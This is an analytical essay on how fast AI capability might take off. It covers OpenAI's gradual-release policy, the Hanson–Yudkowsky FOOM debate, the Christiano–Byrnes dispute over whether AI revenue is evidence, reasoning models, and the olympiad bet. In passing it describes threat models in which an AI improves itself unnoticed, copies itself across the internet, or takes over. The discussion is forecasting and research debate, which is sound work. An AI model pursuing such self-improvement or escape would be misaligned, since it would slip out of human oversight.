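In February 2023, between the two releases, OpenAI set out its view of takeoff in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would be better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI therefore planned to release successively stronger systems and learn from how people used them.

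The copy on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, describes four possible futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. One reason was that an early start might make coordination easier. The other was that the later AGI arrived, the more compute overhang there would be, meaning existing computing power not yet used for the most advanced AI. If someone found a way to build AGI with 1% of the world's AI chips, they could scale it up a hundredfold without manufacturing anything, and takeoff could be very fast. If it needed half of all the chips, they could only double it before having to wait for new factories.

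*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument and lists things that could undermine it, such as a sudden increase in the capital available for chips. ChatGPT's success was the sort of event that could cause one. The paper also points out that a moratorium on large training runs would add to the overhang, since chips would accumulate in the meantime. This is an argument against the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Even if short timelines do slow takeoff, the extra years to prepare for a later AGI could matter more.

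Altman was stating a preference more than a forecast. He wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could confirm or refute that. He made a firmer prediction that spring, when he told a reporter to expect a "very slow takeoff". According to The Decoder, OpenAI later came to describe AGI as a continuous process of incremental improvements.

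Safety researchers doubted both the argument and the motive. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, read a draft and told Altman that he expected sharp changes, which continuous product releases would not smooth out. He also thought the policy looked like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy agreed that short timelines might help coordination in principle, but only if companies tried to coordinate, and said that ChatGPT had massively sped up the race between them. Scott Alexander opened his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* by imagining a fine statement from ExxonMobil that promised to do everything environmentalists want once climate change became a real threat.

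The suspicion was reasonable, because the policy OpenAI judged safest also suited its business. The overhang argument may still be right, but OpenAI's support is poor evidence for it.

### Effective accelerationism

Accelerationists agreed with OpenAI that people learn about AI by releasing it, though for different reasons. The physicist Guillaume Verdon announced the e/acc movement in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. This was six months before ChatGPT's release, so the founders' optimism cannot have come from ChatGPT. Later supporters included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

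ChatGPT made AI's potential visible to the public, and arguments about AI safety that had circulated in a small subculture suddenly had a large audience. The open letter calling for a pause drew over a thousand initial signatures, many of them from AI researchers. Effective accelerationists were reacting to technologists who feared their own work. The movement's founders didn't reject all safety research, and one of them, who goes by Bayeslord, described it as valuable "reliability engineering". The phrase fits the accelerationist hope that people can correct AI's faults in use. That hope rests on an assumption about takeoff but doesn't amount to a prediction.

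A search found no dated statements from 2022 or 2023 in which Verdon, Andreessen or Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of warnings about AI, discussed the pace or shape of AI progress. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 surprised them. Their arguments in this period were about who should be free to build AI and how much fear should guide those who do.

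### Who changed their minds on the safety side

In an interview in March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky said that he had not expected people to reach AGI simply by making neural networks larger, and that GPT-4 had got further than he thought this method would go. He was no longer willing to rule out that a future GPT-6 would end the world. That is a change in his timeline, but he also made a small concession about takeoff, saying that he had come to expect "a bit more" that AI would stay near human level for a while, with strange results. He attributed his mistake to finding it easier to picture an AI with every ability than one with only some.

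Yudkowsky conceded nothing more. Asked how his model of intelligence had changed, he answered "very little". He thought FOOM would clearly begin once AIs were better than people at building AI, and GPT-4 was not. He also denied that the path from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been smooth. The loss might have fallen predictably, he said, but people outside OpenAI had watched a model suddenly acquire new kinds of ability, and he knew of nobody who had predicted those in advance. Bommarito and Katz had predicted one, passing the bar exam, though only after testing a model that was already halfway there. Yudkowsky's point holds better for forecasts made from GPT-3 in 2020.

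One LessWrong reader drew a prediction from his chart with the village idiot and doubted it would come true. If GPT-2, from 2019, was about as clever as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 was cleverer than the village idiot, AI had crossed the wide part of the chart in four years. The short remaining distance to Einstein should then take a year at most. No Einstein-level system had appeared by the spring of 2024, so on this reading the chart was wrong.

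Commenters suggested this was because GPT-4 doesn't fit on a single scale of ability. It beats most people at some tasks and fails at others that anyone can do. One commenter compared it with chess programs, which were superhuman at spotting short tactics long before they could beat the best players. While a program is far below human level, its strongest skills determine how well it does, but near human level its weakest skills hold it back. Progress therefore seems to slow as AI approaches human level. The commenter added that this effect should be weaker for an AI whose weaknesses resemble our own, so a sudden takeoff would be more likely if AI had a humanlike design.

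Others moved the opposite way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario that he later said was heading towards superintelligence in 2028. In 2023, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote that he now expected a faster takeoff than the scenario implied and probably slightly shorter timelines. When a reader pointed out that his employer seemed to expect the reverse, he replied that a lot of people at OpenAI were mistaken. It is unclear how much GPT-4 influenced his change of view.

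### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

GPT-4 also led people to revisit the 2008 debate. The most careful review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (LessWrong, 2023), searches some 700 pages that the two men produced between 2008 and 2013 for claims on which strong evidence had since come in. For each claim, it asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what followed, which is an informal version of the likelihood ratio.

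| Yudkowsky's position | Who did better | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-written database of facts, will not lead to AI | Yudkowsky | Modern systems make no use of it |
| AI will come before uploaded brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | Both men had been very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers reuse and combine parts of trained networks |
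| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | A better design for language models also helps with images and speech |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson | Most progress since 2012 has needed vastly more compute |
| Accumulated human knowledge matters little | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but GPT-4 learned from human writing |
| Simple designs will generalise widely | Unclear | The author could not find Yudkowsky clearly saying so at the time |

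The fifth row is the most relevant to takeoff. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind as clever as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. An AI that needs so little hardware could improve itself in a basement without anyone noticing. If it needs huge data centres, it has to buy, rent or steal them first, which takes time and attracts attention. According to the review, the compute used in leading training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, or about 65,000-fold in total. This makes the basement version of FOOM much less likely, but an AI already running in a large data centre could still find better algorithms there.

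The author concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", but thought the result could be anything from a draw to a clear win. The sample was small, and the author admitted that it might omit important statements. Yudkowsky had recently judged the same debate quite differently. In his March interview, he said that Hanson had expected many hand-built specialised systems, while he himself had expected a carefully designed one that learned from data. He said that simply making networks bigger had worked instead, and that this was even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

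Commenters disagreed with the review about individual rows too. Some would have given Yudkowsky the third row, because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch and trained models can't easily share knowledge. Others replied that researchers had come close to such sharing by averaging the weights of two networks, although the networks usually need to share the early part of their training. On the fifth row, one commenter suggested that sending modern chips back to 2008 might have helped researchers invent today's methods a little sooner, but sending modern papers back would have got them very far on the computers they had.

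A later comment used this disagreement to question the whole exercise. The commenter distinguished predicting the future from writing things that people will later take for correct predictions, and called the second the skill of astrologers. If serious readers still dispute whether a prediction came true after the evidence is in, it may never have been a prediction. The review's author had reached a similar view while searching the text, and advised ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 would pass that test, because the company wrote down numbers before the model finished training. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had left a comparably specific forecast about takeoff.

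## Whether AI revenue is evidence for a gradual takeoff, 2023–2026

In a 2023 forum thread, Christiano tried to derive a testable prediction about AI revenue from the sudden-takeoff view. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how to control brain-like AI, replied that his own belief in a sudden takeoff implied nothing about the sales of existing AI companies. Their exchange helps explain why people can disagree about what the same sales figures mean. By late 2026 those figures were more than a hundred times larger than in 2023.

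### Christiano's calculation

Most safety researchers accept that AI will eventually make the economy grow explosively. Christiano wrote that they disagree about how large AI's effects will be before that. He proposed measuring those effects by the yearly revenue of general AI systems before AI can double world output every year.

On the gradual view, AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, so automating the whole economy looks like a continuation of the earlier trend. On the sudden view, takeoff begins while revenue is lower. Christiano did not know how much lower, so he allowed anything from $10 million a year, roughly the scale of ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the gradual view's figure.

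He then spread the sudden view's probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same weight. Going from $10 million to $10 trillion takes six tenfold increases, so on the sudden view takeoff has a one-in-six chance of starting while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million, the same chance between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on.

Suppose revenue reaches $1 billion and no takeoff has happened. On the gradual view, this was practically certain. On the sudden view, it had a two in three chance, because revenue has passed through two of the six steps. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 to 2 in favour of the gradual view. In general, if takeoff still hasn't happened once revenue has covered a share *s* of the range, the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 at $10 billion, 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion.

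Christiano guessed that revenue from very large, general-purpose models would be around $1 billion in 2023, so he thought the first of these updates was already due. He was frustrated that people who expect a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, were "not owning the predictions of their view". He argued that the gradual view practically required the growth that had occurred, while the sudden view merely allowed it.

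He also conceded that, before takeoff, the test can only count against a sudden takeoff. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end at noon, and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment between nine and noon. After nine, each minute that the world doesn't end makes Bob's view a little less likely, and nothing that happens before the end can reverse this. Christiano thought that people who expect a sudden takeoff were in Bob's position and that this was simply how the evidence worked.

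### The same calculation with 2026 revenue

Christiano also made a revenue forecast in the thread. He thought AI was on track for $10 billion a year within two to three years, if not faster, and that the technology of 2023 could easily earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. Revenue grew faster than that. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) give these figures for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which listed its shares in November 2026:

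| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |

OpenAI, which is still private, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That means OpenAI alone was taking in revenue at a rate of more than $13 billion a year by the autumn of 2025, which is within Christiano's two to three years.

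Companies growing this quickly usually quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Together they come to about $131 billion, but neither is audited, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways.

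That is a little over four tenfold steps above $10 million, or 69% of Christiano's range, and the ratio is about 3.2. Christiano accepted in the thread that the range could end at $100 trillion, because on his usual definition the question stays technically open until AI earns about that much. That would make the range seven steps long and lower the ratio to about 2.4. The table applies these ratios to two starting probabilities of a sudden takeoff, one half and one third. The second is about what Christiano gave it before ChatGPT.

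| Yearly AI revenue without a takeoff | Top of the range | Ratio (gradual to sudden) | A 50% belief in sudden takeoff becomes | A one-in-three belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1.5 | 40% | 25% |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 3 | 25% | 14% |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | $10 trillion | 3.2 | 24% | 14% |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | $100 trillion | 2.4 | 29% | 17% |
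| $1 trillion (not yet reached) | $10 trillion | 6 | 14% | 8% |

Accounting disputes hardly change these numbers. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September, well above the later reports, but using that figure raises the ratio only to 3.3. Multiplying the two companies' third-quarter sales by four, instead of using run rates, gives $108 billion and a ratio of about 3. Including other developers' sales would raise the total, but even doubling it would raise the ratio only to 3.8.

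Christiano thought that spending might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on unimportant details such as whether a sale happens within a firm or between two firms. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of it is due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, the two companies' spending due by then is about $300 billion a year, which would give a ratio of nearly 4. These are plans, though, and OpenAI's sales had stopped growing when the reports came out. Still, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue sounded nearly ruled out on his model, and these two companies have now committed to more than $1.6 trillion of spending.

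### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes described his view as "probably fast takeoff", meaning less than two years between the time when people widely know how AGI algorithms basically work and the start of explosive growth, though he was not sure that this counted as fast. He also thought that language models were not an early form of AGI, and that no early form existed yet. On his view, then, Christiano was asking how much money a certain category of ordinary software would make. Christiano had noticed that a belief in sudden takeoff does not settle the answer, but he then treated an even spread of probability as that belief's prediction.

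Byrnes illustrated the problem with this using tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law of conservation of energy does not determine tritium's half-life, the time it takes half of a sample to decay. It would be a mistake to treat the law as a uniform probability distribution over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the measured half-life as evidence against it. A physicist would use conservation of energy to predict the total energy of the decay products and other knowledge of nuclear physics to predict the half-life, and needing that other knowledge is no reason to doubt the law.

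Byrnes would forecast AI revenue from what the systems could do, how they might improve and how large the markets were. He did not know what figure he would reach, but he objected to Christiano choosing one for him. He did not think less of the sudden takeoff hypothesis because it doesn't predict revenue, just as he did not think less of plate tectonics for that reason.

Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed always includes a claim about what comes before. If systems that Byrnes would not call AGI transform the world first, he argued, that is a gradual takeoff, and Byrnes's concept of AGI matters much less to anyone trying to reduce the risks. Believing in a sudden takeoff therefore means believing that revenue from earlier systems will stay below something like $10 trillion a year, and some level of revenue has to count as evidence against that belief. If the people who hold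 it would not name that level, Christiano would keep updating based on his own best guess of it.

He saw one realistic way to expect a sudden takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems. Someone might have reasons to think AGI is so close that revenue cannot grow large before it arrives. He said his disagreement with such a person would be mostly about timelines.

This reply shows the weak point in the tritium comparison. Conservation of energy holds whatever tritium's half-life is, but whether a takeoff is sudden depends on how much AI earns beforehand. Byrnes accepted the point. He said he expected AI not to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did unless it became importantly different from today's language models, but he didn't think anyone had seen much evidence on that yet.

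### Where the revenue might level off

Byrnes then proposed a different future, in which language models become about as important as the internet, cars or the printing press, but no more so. That would be enormous by everyday standards, but he doubted it would matter much to safety research. People care about gradual takeoff partly because it should bring small failures that resemble the catastrophic ones, and partly because it would change the world so much that present plans no longer fit. Byrnes thought language models could become as important as the internet without causing such failures or making present plans obsolete.

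Christiano asked where AI revenue would level off. If Byrnes spread his probability over many possible levels, then revenue passing $10 billion or $100 billion had to be some evidence against his view. Byrnes could avoid this only by putting nearly all of his probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and Christiano could not see why revenue would be able to reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

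Byrnes replied with the example of translation, an industry supposedly worth $60 billion a year. Tourists were already using free machine translation on the web in the 1990s, although it was terrible. He argued that nobody reasonable could have predicted that AI short of AGI would stay below $1 billion a year forever. Christiano's theory made the obvious prediction that AI would pass $1 billion and the controversial prediction that it would pass $100 trillion, and Byrnes thought that confirming the first should not change anyone's mind about the second.

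But Christiano had not been sure beforehand that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or help programmers, and he wasn't sure how much further it would go. If models kept getting more useful every year, he would become more sceptical that any fundamental divide separated them from AGI. Defenders of the divide could still say after each new achievement that it had not needed real thinking. Christiano thought they could plausibly keep doing this until the very end, "if you are shameless enough".

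Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models, including himself, should update. Beyond that, he thought there was nothing more to learn from the $1 billion, which was tiny beside an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year. If anything, he found the number surprisingly low, "for now".

Byrnes had also spent part of a week working out where he expected language models to stall, and he posted an outline without the technical details. He expected them mainly to assist clever people, not replace them. He thought their design kept them from reliably inventing new concepts, noticing contradictions in old ones and permanently learning the results, over and over, without going off course. He thought a future system that could do this might reach far beyond human ability within a couple of years of its basic method becoming widely known, and perhaps sooner. He added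 that he could be totally wrong. The exchange ended there, and Byrnes had not named a revenue figure that would change his mind.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky, writing that someone who divides thinking into a weak kind and a strong kind will look at what a model produces, not at what it earns. Yudkowsky may have become less certain about how much money the weak kind can make without becoming less certain that the two kinds exist. Even after accepting a likelihood ratio of about 4, someone who was nearly sure of sudden takeoff can still think it by far the most likely outcome. With the late 2026 ratio of 3.2, for instance, someone who started at 95% would now be at 86%.

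Christiano objected that people who found sudden takeoff more plausible did not acknowledge the evidence against it, not that they still held that view. He said that evidence on a messy subject normally favors one realistic view over another by about a factor of two at most, and that ten such factors take someone from 99.9% to 50%. People who dismiss a couple of them every few years will never notice that they are wrong.

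### Which premise does the work

The ratio of 3.2 depends heavily on how Christiano spread the probability. He used a logarithmic scale, on which $131 billion is more than two thirds of the way to $10 trillion. An even spread in dollars, where $131 billion is just over 1% of the way, gives a ratio of 1.01. If the obvious uses of AI guaranteed at least $1 billion, as Byrnes argued, the range starts there and the ratio falls to 2.1. For someone who put all the probability above $1 trillion, the ratio is 1.

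A logarithmic scale is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea how much AI will earn before takeoff. It also suits the basement version of FOOM that Yudkowsky defended in 2008, in which takeoff could easily have come while AI was earning almost nothing. The revenue since then is evidence against that view by a factor of two or three, but it is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's view.

Byrnes's position assumes that language models differ in kind from AGI. If so, their revenue has a ceiling, which may be far above $131 billion; otherwise, nothing obvious would stop revenue at any particular level. Sales figures can test this assumption only when they approach the ceiling, and the two men's definitions also made the test harder to apply. Byrnes thought the internet's effect on the economy was worth more than $10 trillion, which Christiano doubted. If Byrnes is right, an AI industry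 that levelled off at the importance of the internet might already have passed the point at which Christiano would call the takeoff gradual. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, by the World Bank figure that Mint cites, so $10 trillion would be about 8% of it.

Another participant in the thread thought Christiano's calculation was about dates. On this reading, Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now, Christiano did not, and it hasn't, so the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.5. They also shift towards people who think AGI is impossible. Christiano more or less agreed, but he preferred to say that Yudkowsky expected weak AI to have little impact, while he himself expected it to have a lot. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, so part of what looks like evidence about takeoff is evidence about timelines.

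### Revenue compared with ability

Christiano probably conceded too much when he said that nothing could favour a sudden takeoff in advance. His calculation uses only revenue, but AI becoming far more capable while earning little would support Yudkowsky's picture of a world that hardly changes until the end. A participant in a later discussion claimed that this was already happening. To them, the best models' economic effects seemed surprisingly small given how clever and easily available the models were, which looked like a win for Yudkowsky over Christiano.

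Someone else replied that AI companies' revenue was about 0.4% of US output and was tripling each year, which on a logarithmic scale was closer to what Christiano had expected. But the same person thought Christiano had once expected revenue to exceed $10 trillion before any AI could easily take over the world, and had since moved away from that view. This person now considered $10 trillion unlikely, but still thought revenue would probably exceed $1 trillion by that point. A search found no later comment by Christiano or Byrnes on the revenue calculation, though Christiano made new forecasts about takeoff in 2026.

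Revenue would have to grow about 76-fold to get from $131 billion to $10 trillion. Reported figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together sold a little over five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025. At that pace, they would reach $10 trillion in a little under three years. It would take about four years if their revenue tripled every year, and more than six if it doubled. If an AI capable of taking over arrived within three years, it would therefore probably come before the trillions in revenue that Christiano had expected, even if revenue rose smoothly until then.

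Growth may also be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, when the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, which Hindustan Times attributes largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. If sales level off for years while models keep improving, the evidence will start to favour the sudden view. If sales and models stall together, that would support Byrnes's expectation that language models will plateau, but it would not show how fast a takeoff would be once someone built the kind of AI he has in mind.

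## Reasoning models and the mathematics olympiad bet, 2024–2025

Until 2024, AI companies improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. It scored so far above earlier models in mathematics and programming that many people saw a break in the trend. In July 2025, the results of reasoning models settled the one notable bet to come out of Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 exchanges.

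### How o1 and o3 worked

Researchers had known since 2022 that large models solve more maths problems when prompted to write out their steps. OpenAI trained models to do this using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model writes many different chains of reasoning for a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes chains like those that reached the right answer more likely. After enough problems, the model checks its work and drops approaches that are failing. Because it can repair a wrong step, it partly avoids the compounding errors that make long tasks so hard. OpenAI did not publish its full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later described a similar one.

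The second change was in how much computing a model uses for each answer, either to think for longer or to write many answers and choose one. OpenAI reported results on the AIME, a US contest of 15 problems with whole-number answers. GPT-4o, its leading ordinary model at the time, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The move from GPT-4o to o1 with one attempt, which included the new training, added 62 percentage points, and going from one attempt to 1,000 added another 19.

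OpenAI announced o3, the next model in the series, in December 2024. Its most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most people find them manageable, but language models had made almost no progress on them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported roughly these scores:

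| Model | Date | Score | Computing cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | about 20% | – |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% | about $20 |
| o3 with 172 times the computing | December 2024 | 87.5% | about $3,400, if cost rose in proportion |

ARC Prize estimated that paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5, so o3 was more expensive than human labour even in its cheaper setting. The more expensive setting scored 12 percentage points higher, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

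### A break in the trend

Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could handle unfamiliar problems, called o3's result a "step-function increase" in ability. The score had risen by 5 points in four years and then by about 70 in seven months. A linear extrapolation from the first two rows of the table would have given another score below 10%. The jump also came from a new method, as someone who expects sudden takeoff would predict.

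The result looks less abrupt given that the o1 preview scored between GPT-4o and o3. ARC-AGI-1 also marks each puzzle only as right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look sudden. The gains were largest in maths, programming and puzzles, where a program can check answers and training by reward works best.

People already cared about programming, so by the standard Christiano suggested in 2021, o1 and o3 should count somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. They are better evidence about smoothness than about speed, however, because people invented the method, and a method that gives one large gain may not give another soon afterwards.

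### Whether expensive reasoning slows takeoff

Some gradualists drew the opposite lesson from o1. The 2024 LessWrong post *CoT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* (CoT stands for "chain of thought") starts from a graph showing o1's performance rising with the logarithm of the computing used, both in training and at answer time. Before GPT-3, according to the post, many people in AI safety expected the first AGI to improve itself rapidly and copy itself across the internet. GPT-3 showed that the first AGI would need a huge computer to train. But training a model took so much more computing than running it that whoever trained the first AGI could still expect to run millions of copies at once.

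With o1, developers could get more ability by spending more at answer time as well as on training, so they would probably do both. The first AGI would then cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run. For example, $1 million pays for about 50,000 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at o3's lower price and about 290 at its higher price. If the first AGI is that expensive, people would have some time to study it before everyone had one on their phone. They might also get a preview of the next model by giving the current one 100 times as much computing for each answer, which would make the results of training a larger model less surprising.

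Commenters disputed nearly every step. One pointed out that no amount of extra thinking would let GPT-2 solve AIME problems, so a weak model given more computing power is an imperfect guide to a strong one. Another argued by analogy with people that if an able person solves a difficult problem in a month and a less able person has failed at it for 20 years, another 20 years probably won't help the less able one.

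The same commenter thought running costs were lower than the post implied. A language model writes about 100 tokens a second, which is about 300 times as fast as a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day. Sixteen AI chips draw about 24 kilowatts and serve around 100 users at once, so each stream of thought, slowed to human speed, needs about 1 watt. A human brain uses 10 to 30 watts. By this estimate, a model that can do a piece of research at all would probably do it faster and with less energy than a person.

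The most serious objection concerned efficiency. The post's author, replying to comments, acknowledged that better model designs might bring only constant-factor improvements. A commenter replied that if ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, a constant factor of 100 is enormous, because it is worth as much as 100 times the hardware and arrives all at once. An expensive early AGI might find such an improvement. Prices were also falling without AGI. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, two months after releasing it to the public.

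Readers also questioned the word "slower". One asked whether the title should say "smoother", since a new way to gain ability presumably brings AGI closer. Another thought AI would still need only months to improve itself to a far higher level, which would be a sharp takeoff for most purposes. The argument supports a smoother start, because the first copies would be few and expensive. It includes no estimate of how long that stage would last, and the 80% price cut suggests it could be short.

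### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that scored about as well as o1 on the AIME. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

The accelerationist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and praised DeepSeek for giving it away. He saw it as a lesson about competition with China and the value of open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing downward trend. He said the race was close because the training method was new and companies were still spending little on it, so several could reach the same level. He expected a period of rapid gains as they spent more.

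R1 is good evidence for Christiano's expectation that leads will be short in crowded fields, since a company with far less money than OpenAI caught up within months. That makes it less likely that one project will pull far ahead of everyone else, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 account of FOOM.

But DeepSeek's training results count against another part of Christiano's view. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a finished language model without showing it any human examples of long reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from about 16% to 71%. Christiano had answered Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example by arguing that AI companies, unlike evolution, would not leave a large ability unused. The companies had left this one unused for some time. They then found it almost simultaneously, so the gain was large but no company kept it to itself.

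### The terms of the bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. Contestants sit two four-and-a-half-hour papers of three problems each and must write full proofs. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that about 8% of contestants win gold. Gold required five complete solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four in the other three.

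Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about AI and the IMO in November 2021. Christiano at first thought a gold medal was well over five years away, but within the week he looked at old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate of the chances. He stated the final terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16% and no figure for the hardest problem. Christiano said that a silver or bronze would not surprise him.

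The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning a claim to be trusted more as a forecaster. One bit is a factor of two. The amount follows from the two probabilities, with Yudkowsky's taken as exactly 16%:

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | log₂ 1.095 = 0.13 bits |

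Someone who trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano about 10% more than Yudkowsky if there was none. A reader turned this into a money bet where each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano risks 333 and Yudkowsky 37. After a gold medal, Christiano would have 667 and Yudkowsky 1,333.

The bet was unlikely to teach anyone much. Christiano would gain about 0.04 bits of evidence on average if his probabilities were right, and Yudkowsky about 0.05 if his were. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have gained him more if an AI won gold, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At one chance in three, a gold medal would have given him about two bits.

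Some readers thought even a factor of two was too much. One said a win for Yudkowsky would move them by about 5%, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed this was reasonable. Another believed most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position.

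Yudkowsky added that the olympiad was not his first choice of subject. He had named several outcomes he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the end of the world and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth but could not find satisfying terms, because Yudkowsky could win only once fewer than four years remained before the end of the world.

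### What Christiano promised to conclude

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that he was too confident about the future in general.

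Moving from 30% to 50% changes the odds of a hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The ratio for transformative AI is 2, so he expected a gold medal to be about as informative about takeoff as about timelines. With his 8% forecast, these figures also imply that he gave an AI gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should have lowered his belief in a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28% if no AI won gold.

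In the same post, he listed what the bet did not test. Companies had spent little on theorem proving, so the bet couldn't show whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he did not expect heavy investment in automated proofs before takeoff. He thought many other questions did bear on these issues, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one they disagreed on.

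### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six olympiad problems, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. Willison notes that people first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. Under Christiano's terms this was a silver outside the time limit, and it did not affect the bet.

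AlphaProof nearly settled whether an AI would solve the hardest problem. It solved problem 6, which only a handful of contestants had managed. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

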